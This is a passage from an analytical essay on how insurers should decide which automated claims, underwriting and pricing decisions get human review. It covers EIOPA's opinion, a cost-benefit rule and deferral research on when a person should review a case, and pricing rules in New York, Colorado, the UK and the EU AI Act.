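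Insurance Europe wanted EIOPA to state that oversight of the whole system, with a human on the loop, is sufficient, arguing that insurers could not otherwise automate their processes. Under its proposal, people would intervene only in "material decisions or anomalies", and automated checks would be enough for low-risk uses. The AAE instead supported a human in the loop, which it considered essential to people's right to understand and challenge automated decisions.

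These positions are closer than they sound, because a denial of disability benefits is surely a material decision. But it matters who identifies the anomalies, because if the model does, no person will review a wrong denial that it classifies as ordinary.

BETTER FINANCE was more worried about uses that insurers dismiss too quickly. Commain argued that seemingly trivial internal uses can disrupt services to customers, and that insurers should complete and document a proper assessment before they call any system low-risk. For example, software that sorts incoming post affects nobody's claim directly, but if it misfiles a medical certificate, another system may close the claim because the certificate is missing. Commain also accepted that smaller insurers may lack the money or staff for effective oversight. They might need to outsource some roles, in which case EIOPA should say what it expects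 of the arrangement.

EIOPA changed the text on several of these points. The final Opinion bases controls on the impact assessment instead of on nature, scale and complexity. EIOPA added criteria covering the number of customers, the vulnerable customers among them, and whether a use is customer-facing or internal. DLA Piper's *AI and insurance* (2025), a law firm's summary of EIOPA's reply to the consultation, notes that the criteria are examples and that insurers must consider the impact on both consumers and themselves. EIOPA also limited its expectations for low-risk systems and added that insurers may outsource oversight tasks but not responsibility.

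EIOPA kept the criterion on discrimination despite Insurance Europe's objection, and broadened it to cover any harm to the individual, with discrimination as an example. It endorsed neither a human in the loop nor a human on the loop for individual decisions. In practice that favours Insurance Europe, since an insurer that has no duty to review individual decisions can choose to oversee only the system.

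The conflict between size and impact remains unresolved. The Opinion still opens its discussion of proportionality with the wording of Solvency II, and in October 2025 a working group of the AAE (2025) again recommended considering both the insurer's characteristics and the impact on customers, without saying which should prevail. The more defensible answer is that impact determines how much protection a decision needs, while size affects how the insurer provides it. The mutual with 20 employees does not need an AI committee and could pay an outside doctor to examine proposed denials. But its claimants need as much protection as those of a large company, and if the mutual cannot afford that, it should not use software to decide whose benefits to stop.

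### When the reviewer lowers the rating

EIOPA's assessment includes how far a system can act autonomously, and those of the NAIC and IAIS include how far people take part in the final decision. A good reviewer prevents harm, so it seems fair to give a system with one a lower harm rating. But the reasoning is circular if the rating also determines whether the insurer needs a reviewer, because a rating that is low only because there is a reviewer could then be used to justify removing the reviewer.

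Imagine an insurer that rates the possible harm of each use from 1 to 5 and takes off two points if a person approves every decision. It requires such approval only for uses with a final rating of 4 or 5. One of its models recommends stopping disability benefits, which the insurer rates at 5. A claims specialist approves every recommendation, so the final rating is:

5 − 2 = 3

Under the insurer's rule, a use rated 3 needs only a monthly sample reviewed, so the insurer gives the specialist other work. The model now stops benefits without anyone's approval, but the recorded rating is still 3. If somebody repeats the assessment, the rating rises to 5 and the specialist has to return. The rating then falls to 3 and the specialist can leave again, so the rule never gives a stable answer. An insurer that repeats the assessment once a year could go most of that year without a reviewer it needs.

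No supervisor tells insurers to subtract points like this, and a careful insurer could use the same factor harmlessly, for instance to decide how thoroughly to test the model. But the lists contain no warning against the circular use, and insurers have a reason to want a low rating because EIOPA expects very little of them for low-impact systems.

The solution is to rate the system first as if no human were involved. The disability model gets a 5, and that rating determines how much review it needs. The insurer can then record a second rating that takes the specialist into account. Risk managers call the first rating inherent risk and the second residual risk. The residual rating of 3 is useful, for instance in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it can't justify removing the specialist because it is valid only while the specialist is there.

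Supportive systems need a slightly different test, in which the insurer assumes that the adjuster accepts the output without checking it. Rating them as if no human were present would make a system that summarizes medical files look harmless, because a summary has no effect if nobody reads it. But if the adjuster believes a summary that leaves out a specialist's note and never opens the file, a claimant could lose their benefits, so the system deserves a high rating. A spelling checker would still get a 1, because little would happen if the adjuster accepted all its suggestions.

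Reviewers still count towards the residual rating, but how much they should lower it depends on their detection rate, the share of the model's wrong outputs that they correct. If they correct 20 of every 100 wrong recommendations to stop benefits, 80 people lose money they are owed, so taking two points off the rating would be generous.

Judging an output by how close it is to the outcome can lead to the same circular reasoning. Suppose investigators examine every high fraud score so thoroughly that the score hardly influences which claims the insurer denies. The insurer concludes that the score is far from the outcome and reassigns the investigators. The score then determines the denials. To decide whether an output needs human review, an insurer has to estimate how close the output would be to the outcome without that review.

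The NAIC's Bulletin already contains part of the remedy, a guideline that the controls for each use should align with the degree of potential harm. The guideline does not mention human involvement, so an insurer that followed it alone would avoid the circularity of using human involvement to decide how much human review is needed.

### Three uses, scored

The following scores are invented. An insurer rates three automated uses on four criteria from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst, and does not improve a score because people review the decisions. The first use settles baggage claims of up to €200, the second is the model used for Ruth's motor quote, and the third denies disability benefits of €1,500 a month.

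| Use | Severity | Difficulty of reversal | Number affected | Vulnerability | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage claim | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Motor quote | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Disability benefit denial | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 15 |

The baggage system handles 40,000 claims a year, but a mistake costs a traveller little and the insurer can correct it with one payment. The motor model prices 500,000 policies. A €60 overcharge would also be easy to refund, but hardly any customer would notice it and ask. The disability system denies only 300 claims a year, but these come from people who are ill and have usually lost their wages.

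The insurer treats totals of 16 or more as high and those from 11 to 15 as medium. The disability denial has the worst possible scores for severity and vulnerability, but it is rated medium, like the motor quote, because it affects few claimants. If the insurer denied 3,000 claims a year instead, the score for number affected might rise from 1 to 3 and the total to 17, which is high, although the harm to each claimant would be the same.

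More criteria can make matters worse. Suppose the insurer adds a score for the effect on its own finances, as EIOPA's list would suggest. The motor model earns most of the company's premiums and gets a 5, while the small disability business gets a 1:

Motor quote: 13 + 5 = 18

Disability benefit denial: 15 + 1 = 16

The quote now looks like the greater risk. Multiplying the original four scores instead of adding them does not help much either, because it gives 90 for the quote and 100 for the denial.

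A simple remedy is a rule that no other score can offset: any use with a severity of 5 is high, whatever its total. But severity alone would miss the damage that small errors do in large numbers. If 100,000 city drivers each overpay €60, they lose €6 million a year. If 30 of the 300 disability denials are wrong, those claimants lose:

30 × €1,500 × 12 = €540,000 a year

The price error costs customers about eleven times as much in total as the disability claim error, but no driver is harmed nearly as much as a disability claimant. The insurer should therefore rate the harm to one person and the harm to all customers separately, because neither measure can replace the other.

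Some factors are hard to express as a number. The AAE warned that the headings "severity" and "likelihood" in EIOPA's annex might lead insurers to quantify factors that are better described in words. In the disability row, for example, another assessor might reasonably give difficulty of reversal a 5 instead of a 4, which would raise the total to 16 and move the use from medium to high. The insurer would learn more from a sentence saying that a claimant can lose a home before an appeal succeeds than from either total, and a low score on another factor could not offset it.

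Scoring a use of automation as a whole also hides differences between customers. Most lost suitcases contain clothes, so a severity score of 1 is about right. Occasionally one contains a hearing aid or a week's medication, and wrongly refusing a €200 claim then does far more harm than the score implies. The insurer could keep the low rating for baggage and still have an employee review every claim that mentions medical items.

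## How a review rule is derived from closeness and harm

After an insurer has rated a model's closeness to the outcome and the harm its errors could do, it still has to decide which files an employee opens. It can start with a table that gives each use a form of review. But under a table like this, an €80 denial gets the same review as an €8,000 one, so the insurer also needs a calculation for individual cases.

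### A table of closeness and harm

Both ratings in the table assume that nobody reviews the output.

| Closeness to the outcome | Small harm to each customer | Serious harm to a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Low: a person weighs the output with much other evidence | Testing before release, because an error seldom changes a result | Testing, and a yearly check on how staff use the output, because they may come to rely on it |
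| Medium: a person decides, but mainly from the output | A sample of decisions afterwards, because most single errors are cheap to correct | A check of the source documents before any adverse decision, because the person may otherwise have the wrong facts |
| High: the output takes effect unless somebody intervenes | Model-level review with a human on the loop, because one wrong factor can affect everyone and no single file would show it | A human in the loop for every adverse decision, because the customer may be unable to undo the harm |

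Ruth Keller's quote belongs at the bottom left. The number of customers affects how thoroughly the insurer should test the kind of model that produced her quote, but it doesn't make reviewing individual quotes more useful. An automatic denial of disability benefits belongs at the bottom right. The one-page summary of a medical file belongs in the cell above it, where the reviewer has to open the original file.

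In slides that NAIC (2026) published, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best drew a similar grid, with impact on one axis and autonomy on the other. Automated endorsement processing, which makes routine changes to policies, has high autonomy but low impact, so Imsirovic mainly wanted to know whether the insurer could contain and reverse its errors. An agent that routes and pays claims is high on both. A tool that summarizes claims for an adjuster has little autonomy, but if adjusters always trust its summaries, it can determine the result almost as much as the agent does. Closeness is therefore a better axis than autonomy for deciding on review.

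Jack Krantz of the consultancy Datos Insights uses seven dimensions, including regulatory exposure, reversibility and the insurer's maturity with AI. With three levels each, they would produce 2,187 cells, and no insurer could write a sensible reason for every one. The extra dimensions are more useful for adjusting the review within a cell.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a model denies a €3,000 claim. A review helps only if the denial is wrong and the reviewer notices. It always takes time, and occasionally the reviewer overturns a denial that was right. The insurer should review the case when:

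p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

- p is the chance that the output is wrong, here 0.04
- d is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, here 0.6
- L is the customer's loss from a wrong output, here €3,000
- c is the cost of the review, here €25
- f is the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct output, here 0.005
- M is the cost of spoiling it, here the €3,000 that the insurer pays without owing it

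The two sides are:

0.04 × 0.6 × €3,000 = €72

€25 + 0.96 × 0.005 × €3,000 = €39.40

The review prevents an expected loss of €72 and costs €39.40, so it is worth doing. It is no longer worth doing if the detection rate, d, falls below about 0.33, because €39.40 ÷ (0.04 × €3,000) ≈ 0.33. The insurer therefore has to measure d. If a reviewer approves everything, d is zero and no claim is large enough to justify the review.

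The result is even more sensitive to f. Correct denials outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, so reviewers have many more chances to overturn a correct denial than to correct a wrong one. If they overturned 1.7% of correct denials instead of 0.5%, the review would cost more than it saved. Some such errors are inevitable. Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society told US regulators that different examiners may reach different outcomes on an identical claim, according to NAIC's July minutes.

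Closeness affects the rule through L and M. Suppose the model produces only a fraud score, and a wrong score changes the final decision in 40% of cases. A wrong score then costs the customer an expected €1,200 instead of €3,000, and M shrinks in the same way. The benefit of checking the score falls to €28.80 and the cost to €30.76, so the review is no longer worth its cost.

Researchers who study automation increasingly count reviewers' mistakes as well. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes nearly the same comparison for software that reads financial documents. It compares the loss from accepting an output automatically with the loss that remains after review plus the cost of the review. The proposal is theoretical, but it adds a useful safeguard by requiring the company to set limits on risk too. If no threshold meets those limits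 in validation, the system isn't fit to work alone, and the company may not relax the threshold after it sees the test errors. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in businesses, also models what human review achieves.

In some places the law forbids automated denials regardless of the result of this calculation. An insurer also should not use the calculation to cancel review in the bottom right cell of the table. If a claimant could lose a home, L is much more than the unpaid benefit, and nobody can estimate it well enough to justify removing the reviewer.

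### Small claims and poorer customers

For a €150 claim, with L and M both at €150 and everything else unchanged, the rule gives a different answer:

0.04 × 0.6 × €150 = €3.60

€25 + 0.96 × 0.005 × €150 = €25.72

The denial goes out unreviewed, as would any denial below about €1,300. Poorer customers tend to own cheaper things and make smaller claims, so they will get less review. Out of 1,000 large denials, 40 are wrong and reviewers correct 24, leaving 16 errors, while all 40 errors remain in 1,000 small denials. One of the fairness metrics in the annex to EIOPA's Opinion compares how often a system's predictions are correct in different groups, and an insurer that applied it to final decisions would see this gap.

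The best defence of the rule is that customers pay for reviews through their premiums. Reviewing 1,000 small denials would cost €25,000 and recover €3,600 for the people wrongly denied. If all these customers are poor, the reviews would leave them worse off as a group.

But that defence gives every euro equal weight. Losing €150 might be an annoyance to one customer and cost another a week's food. For the review to be worthwhile, a euro of the customer's loss would have to count about seven times as much as a euro of cost. That is plausible for some households, but not for most travellers with a lost suitcase. An insurer seldom knows how much a loss would matter to a particular household, and collecting income data to find out would create other problems. It can instead look at what the claim is for, and review denials that involve a fridge or a wheelchair even when the sum is small.

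It can also make errors rarer or reviews better targeted. If the insurer makes 10,000 small denials a year, 400 customers wrongly lose €60,000 between them. A €10,000 investigation that halved the error rate would save them €30,000 a year. And if customers can ask for a review with one click, those who ask will more often be right than those who don't. Suppose 40% of them are:

0.4 × 0.6 × €150 = €36

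€25 + 0.6 × 0.005 × €150 = €25.45

Now the review is worth its cost even at €150, although customers who don't understand the denial letter may never ask for one. Leaving small denials unreviewed is reasonable if the insurer tests the model properly and makes it easy to object. Without those protections, the rule gives poorer customers worse service.

### Whose loss to count

L has to be the customer's loss. An insurer that wrongly denies a €3,000 claim keeps the €3,000, and loses only what it later spends on complaints and lawsuits. Suppose that averages €100 per wrong denial. With p and d as before, the choice of L reverses which cases are worth reviewing:

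| Error | Customer's loss | Insurer's loss | Benefit of review, using the customer's loss | Benefit of review, using the insurer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies €3,000 that it owes | €3,000 | €100 | €72 | €2.40 |
| Pays €3,000 that it doesn't owe | €0 | €3,000 | €0 | €72 |

If the formula counted the insurer's own losses, the insurer would have employees double-check payments while denials went out unread. It would still have a human in the loop, and its costs might well fall. Insurers have good reason to look for overpayments, since fraud raises everyone's premiums, but that is a separate purpose and needs its own budget. The rule works only if effects on customers are kept separate from effects on the insurer's finances, as they are in EIOPA's list.

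Wrongly denying a €3,000 claim does harm, even though the insurer keeps the money the customer loses. People buy insurance because a €3,000 loss hurts one household far more than it hurts thousands of policyholders who share it. If the denial were harmless because the total amount of money stays the same, no insurer would ever need to pay a claim.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

So far every denial has had the same 4% chance of being wrong. Many models also produce a confidence score for each case, and an insurer can use it to choose which ones to review. Rearranged to isolate p, the rule becomes:

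p > (c + f·M) ÷ (d·L + f·M)

For the €3,000 denial, the threshold is (25 + 15) ÷ (1,800 + 15), or 2.2%. Denials with a higher chance of error go to an adjuster, and the rest take effect without review. For a €150 denial the threshold is 28%, so an adjuster would still review a small denial if its chance of error was high enough.

The idea comes from pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rule for a machine that can decline to answer, an ability now known as the reject option. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule: the machine should decline when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from declining. For example, if the loss is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, a machine with two possible answers should give one only when its probability of being correct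 exceeds 80%, according to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020).

Chow's rule puts one fixed cost on declining to decide, no matter who takes over the case. If reviewers caught every error and never made one, the insurer's threshold would be c ÷ L, or 0.8% for the €3,000 denial. Allowing for realistic reviewer errors raises it to 2.2%, so fallible reviewers should get fewer cases. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a general formula in which the threshold is a ratio of the costs of declining, being right and being wrong. The choice of loss affects the threshold much more than reviewer errors do. An insurer that entered its own €100 loss in place of the customer's €3,000 would raise c ÷ L from 0.8% to 25%.

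A case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the adjuster. Learning to defer, a family of methods that grew out of the reject option, accounts for this. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces it to Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, who trained a model and its deferral rule together in 2016, and to Madras and colleagues, who added the human expert's decisions to the loss function in 2018. In the resulting rule, given by Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), the model defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right.

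Suppose a model is 70% sure of a repair estimate, and an adjuster with the same photographs would be right 60% of the time. Deferring to the adjuster would make the result worse, even though the model is unsure. On an injury claim, the model might be 90% sure and a specialist right 97% of the time, so the specialist should decide. This version treats all errors as equally bad, so an insurer would still have to weight them by L. It also assumes the expert decides in the model's place, but an insurance reviewer usually sees the model's answer first and may simply accept it.

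Recent results suggest that routing can work but often leaves most cases to people. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, tested it on questions about financial reports. One AI component answered, another scored the answer, and answers above a threshold went out without review. Human experts first marked a sample of answers, and a statistical test approved only thresholds that kept errors below 5% of the released answers. As the experts marked more answers, the share that could go out unreviewed rose from 2.5% to 24%, and about 1.2% of those unreviewed answers were wrong. Simpler rules that trusted consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of questions.

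*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) applies routing to hospital records, as if an insurer were sorting requests for prior authorization (approval of treatment in advance). The model was right on 35% of all cases. Above a confidence of 0.8, it was right on 93%, but only 3% of cases qualified. At 0.95, it was right on 98.6%, and about 0.9% of cases qualified. An insurer that needed error rates below 2% would therefore save very little work.

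### Calibration and confident errors

Routing needs calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among all the denials it gives a 4% chance of error, about 4% turn out to be wrong. Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that in real problems they usually aren't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance if the estimates contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case. An insurer might need one threshold for theft and another for storm damage.

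Suppose the model estimates a 1% chance of error when the true chance is 4%. The €3,000 denial falls below the 2.2% threshold and is sent without review, although a review would have been worth €32.60 more than it cost. Over 10,000 such denials, the lost value is €326,000.

A model with too little confidence in its answers causes unnecessary reviews. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a system for finding defects in industrial surfaces sent every case below 90% confidence to a person. That meant reviewing 237 of 270 cases, though the model had got only two of those 237 wrong. At €25 a review, each error found would have cost nearly €3,000.

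Calibration describes average error rates, so it can't identify the individual errors that a model makes with high confidence. If a model correctly assigns a 1% chance of error to each of 10,000 denials, about 100 will be wrong, and no adjuster will see them because 1% is below the threshold. These errors may also be unevenly spread. Ruth's photographs looked like those of any dented bumper, so a model could have been very confident in its €1,850 estimate even though a beam behind the plastic was bent.

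There is better evidence from breast screening than from insurance on using a score to decide how much human review a case gets. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read scans that the system scored from 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, with 44% less reading work in the AI group. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, were 12% lower in the AI group, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

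Routing clearly helped there. But in a separate retrospective study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of the software that MASAI used gave its top score to only 45% of interval cancers. The other 55% would have had one reader instead of two. Some of those cancers were probably not visible at screening, so a second reader would not have caught them all. But at least one radiologist looked at every woman's scan in the trial, whereas nobody reviews confident denials if an insurer lets them take effect automatically.

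Routing can also change how well reviewers work. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that common deferral methods send people a disproportionate share of whichever class was rare in the training data. They then had 226 participants classify galaxies from deferred images. People whose queue consisted mostly of one type were less accurate on that type than people with a balanced queue, perhaps because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers. Classifying galaxies is very different from reviewing claims, but the finding is a good reason to measure d on the queue that the routing rule produces, since a detection rate from a random set of files may be too high.

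### When reviewers run out of time

Suppose the rule sends 250 denials a day to a team that can examine 100. Reviewing them in order of arrival would waste time on cases where human review helps little. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows that the best policy gives people the cases where their advantage over the model is largest. The shortage adds a penalty to every review, called a "shadow price", which rises until the team can handle the remaining cases.

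If the hundredth-best case is worth €60 more than its review costs, the shadow price is about €60. The threshold for a €3,000 denial then rises:

(25 + 60 + 15) ÷ (1,800 + 15) = 5.5%

The denial with a 4% chance of error no longer qualifies for review, although reviewing it would still do more good than harm. If some files take much longer to review than others, the insurer should rank them by benefit per minute of review.

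The shadow price also shows what the shortage costs customers. Another reviewer who handled 20 denials a day would prevent up to €1,200 a day in losses beyond the cost of the reviews. An insurer that raises its threshold to fit its staff has therefore made a budget decision, and should record it as one so that the higher threshold isn't mistaken for a finding that the cases were safe.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) studied a system that refers a case only when the expected cost of an error exceeds the full cost of referral, including the delay to later cases. As the queue grows, the threshold for referral generally rises, so a case must be more doubtful before a person reviews it. In insurance, this could mean that an adjuster reads a customer's denial in a quiet week but not after a storm. The model assumes that experts are always right, which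 makes referral look better than it would be in a claims department. For serious harms, an insurer should bring in more adjusters instead of raising the threshold.

Tired reviewers pose a related problem. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their own method tracks an expert's recent accuracy and sends that expert fewer cases when accuracy drops, though they tested it only on simulated experts. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead tracks accumulated workload and sets upper and lower limits on the share of cases sent to people. For most insurers, a daily cap on files would be simpler and less intrusive than scoring every adjuster hourly.

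A high threshold also makes wrong denials hard to detect, because an insurer seldom learns whether an unreviewed denial was right. If the model is wrong more often than its stated confidence implies, the evidence is in cases that nobody reviews. The algorithm from Saketos and colleagues assumes low accuracy at each confidence level until completed reviews show otherwise. An insurer can get similar protection by auditing a random sample of the denials that fell below the threshold and using the errors it finds to correct p.

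## Review of pricing and underwriting models

Prices set by a model affect customers directly, yet employees almost never look at a price before the customer does. Insurers keep case-level review for underwriting, mostly for applications that a model refers or refuses. That division is sensible, but it means that protecting customers in pricing depends almost entirely on how well people test the model. Most of the rules on pricing models concern those tests.

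### Quotes that nobody reads

Ruth Keller's quote appeared on her screen in about a second. Drivers who use a comparison website see dozens of prices at once, and an insurer that quoted the next morning would lose those sales. Insurers also quote for many more people than they insure, so employees who checked quotes by hand would spend most of their time on people who buy elsewhere.

Often an employee could not change the price anyway. In many US states, motor and home insurers must file their rates with the regulator and then charge what they filed. An employee who took €20 off Ruth's premium because it seemed high would be treating her differently from other drivers with the same risk, which these laws exist to prevent. The employee could correct a fact, such as another driver's accident recorded as hers, but would then have to charge the price the formula produced.

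Even where the law allows changes, reading quotes is a poor way to find errors. Suppose a faulty factor adds €20 to every policy:

500,000 × €20 = €10 million a year

Each review costs €25, so even an employee who caught every error would spend more than the €20 saved for each customer. In practice, the employee would catch almost none, because a price of €440 looks as plausible as the correct €420. Reviewing all 500,000 quotes would cost €12.5 million and leave almost all of the €10 million in overcharges uncorrected. A team that spent €200,000 testing the model could eliminate the overcharges with one correction.

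### What the tests have to find

Testers can compare the claims a model predicted with the claims that customers made. They need a lot of policies to do it, because claims are rare and expensive. Take drivers who make 0.06 claims a year at €5,000 each. Most cost the insurer nothing and a few cost it €5,000 or more, so the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is large for a single policy:

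√(0.06 × 5,000²) ≈ €1,225

For the average of a group, it shrinks with the square root of the number of policies:

| Policies in the group | Random variation in the average yearly cost | Can testers see a €20 error? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,225 | No |
| 1,000 | €39 | No |
| 15,000 | €10 | Just about |
| 500,000 | €1.70 | Easily |

Real claims also vary in size, which adds to the variation. A fault that affects a small group can therefore last for years, although one that affects everybody is easy to find. If the model overcharges 1,000 drivers of wheelchair-adapted cars by €20, the insurer would need about 15 years of claims to detect it. For such groups, an actuary has to examine the rating factor itself and the evidence for it.

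Collecting the right total in premiums is weak evidence that an insurer charges each customer the right price. If 250,000 city drivers each pay €20 too much and 250,000 rural drivers each pay €20 too little, the total is still correct. Testers therefore have to compare predictions with claims separately for each kind of customer. This comparison would still miss faults outside the risk model, such as an old table of factors left in the website's code.

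| Fault | Why one quote looks normal | Test that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| The city factor is out of date | The model applied the factor as set | Predicted against actual claims, by area and by year |
| A harmless-looking factor stands in for ethnic origin | The factor has some link to risk | Prices for different groups with the same expected claims |
| Loyal customers pay more each year | Each rise is small | The renewal price against a new customer's price for the same risk |
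| The website uses old factors | The price is in the usual range | A fresh calculation of live quotes from the approved formula |
| A supplier changes how it codes car models | The file shows a valid code | The mix of codes this month against last month |

A computer can run several of these tests on every quote, and this is still model-level review if people examine only the results. The insurer also has to decide before testing what result would make it withdraw the model, because a team that has just spent a year building a model will find reasons to accept a bad result.

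The test for ethnic origin is hard to run because insurers mostly do not know their customers' ethnic origin. The EU recently made such testing somewhat easier. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law that amended the EU's AI Act, companies may, as an exception, process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. This permission also covers systems outside the high-risk class, so it could help Ruth's insurer if its price model counts as AI, but the permission does not require companies to check those systems for bias.

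### New York and Colorado

New York's financial regulator adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on 11 July 2024. It applies to insurers authorized in the state that use AI systems or external consumer data for underwriting and pricing, according to Katten's *NYDFS Releases Circular Letter on the Use of AI and Data*. Insurers must complete and document a three-step assessment, according to Alston & Bird (2024), another law firm. The insurer first checks whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers or on a protected class. If it does, the insurer needs a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Even with one, the insurer must search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs.

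Suppose a life insurer's model uses a credit-based score and accepts 80% of applicants from one ethnic group and 60% from another. The insurer might explain the gap by pointing to a link between the score and death rates. It would then have to test alternatives, such as a version that uses prescription records instead. If that version predicts deaths about as well and accepts 80% of the first group and 72% of the second, the insurer would struggle to defend the original.

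Hinshaw's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence and External Data* (2024) notes that the regulator's letter is guidance and signals its enforcement priorities. An insurer that ignores it therefore risks enforcement under the anti-discrimination laws behind it. The three steps test for unequal treatment, so they would miss a fault that adds €20 to everybody's premium. State laws against excessive rates are better suited to that kind of fault.

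Colorado passed its statute, SB 21-169, in 2021, and its insurance regulator introduced rules for life insurers first, in 2023. On 20 August 2025 the regulator extended the rules to private motor and health insurers, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025). These insurers had to report progress by 1 December 2025 and comply by 1 July 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management Obligations* (2025).

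The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) is mostly about model-level review. Under it, an insurer's board or a board committee oversees the governance framework, and a group from departments such as legal, actuarial, data science and customer service governs the models. The insurer keeps an inventory of models with version numbers, explains material changes, monitors for model drift and describes the quantitative tests it ran for race discrimination. It also gives customers the information they need "to take meaningful action" after an adverse decision. Each year an officer signs a compliance report of at most ten pages, or the insurer submits a plan to correct any failures to comply.

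The regulation names a human decision-maker only for health insurers' decisions to modify or deny a request to authorize care. When a model informs such a decision, a health care provider acting for the insurer must be ultimately responsible for it. This fits the principle that outputs need stricter review when they affect customers more directly and more harmfully, although a provider can be responsible for a decision without having examined it.

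The rules are weak in scope because they cover only external consumer data and the models that use them. For motor insurers, such data include credit scores, court records, purchasing habits and data from devices that record how people drive. But an insurer that prices only from its own application form and claims history can attest that it uses no external data and is then exempt from the framework, even if the factor it uses to adjust prices by city is badly wrong. The source of the data is of some use in judging the risk of hidden discrimination, but of little use in judging the size of an error.

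### Renewal prices in the United Kingdom

British home and motor insurers offered new customers low prices and then raised them a little at each renewal, mostly for people who were unlikely to leave. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) estimated in 2019 that six million policyholders were paying high or very high prices, and that they would have saved £1.2 billion a year by paying the average for their risk. This harm was almost invisible in any one customer's file. The models worked as their designers intended, so they would have passed an accuracy test.

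Since January 2022, the FCA has barred home and motor insurers from charging a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new customer who bought through the same channel. The rule suits automated checking unusually well because the insurer can run each renewing customer through its new-business model and compare the two prices. A computer can check every case, while people review the exceptions and confirm that the comparison is fair. The FCA also required a senior manager at each insurer to attest to compliance, which gave that manager a personal reason to ask how the comparison worked.

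But an insurer can comply with the rule while overcharging new and renewing customers equally. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which has applied to products on sale since July 2023, is broader. It requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to provide fair value, meaning a reasonable relationship between the price and the benefits. Firms must also monitor results for different groups of customers, including vulnerable ones. A £440 policy that includes a £20 overcharge could easily be judged fair value, though. The insurer is more likely to find the error by comparing predicted and actual claims, and the Duty then makes it hard to justify not correcting it.

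None of the New York, Colorado or UK pricing rules requires a person to approve a quote.

### Life and health insurance under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk any AI system intended for "risk assessment and pricing" of individuals in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the phrase broadly. Risk assessment includes evaluating a person's risk to decide whether to offer, refuse or revoke cover, and on what terms. A system that does only this is high-risk even if another system calculates the premium. The draft also applies the classification to systems for accident and sickness cover, private long-term care insurance, personal pensions and policies that repay a loan when the borrower dies. Adding a fraud-detection feature to a pricing system does not change its classification.

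The Commission excludes claims management from the high-risk category, even for health insurance, while conceding that the outcome might affect a person's enjoyment of the insurance. A model is therefore high-risk if it adds €10 a month to a sickness policy but not if it rejects claims under the same policy, although a wrong rejection usually does far more harm. The fault is in the Act's list, because the Commission's reading follows its wording, which names pricing and risk assessment.

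The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk. *High-risk AI systems*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, gives the conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for an assessment. Software that turns scanned application forms into text might qualify. A pricing model probably would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and estimating a person's health risk from personal data is clearly profiling.

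#### When the duties apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the duties for life and health insurance models from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Many guides still give the original date for high-risk systems. The regulation dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, a few days before the old deadline. Lawmakers attributed the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and of national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one standard, on quality management, while the others were still in development.

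Systems in use before December 2027, such as a life insurer's pricing model released in November 2027, are exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly. Insurers refit their models to new claims every year or so, and it is debatable whether refitting counts as a significant design change when the formula stays the same. A cautious insurer would assume that it can count, since refitting can change every customer's price.

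#### What the duties require

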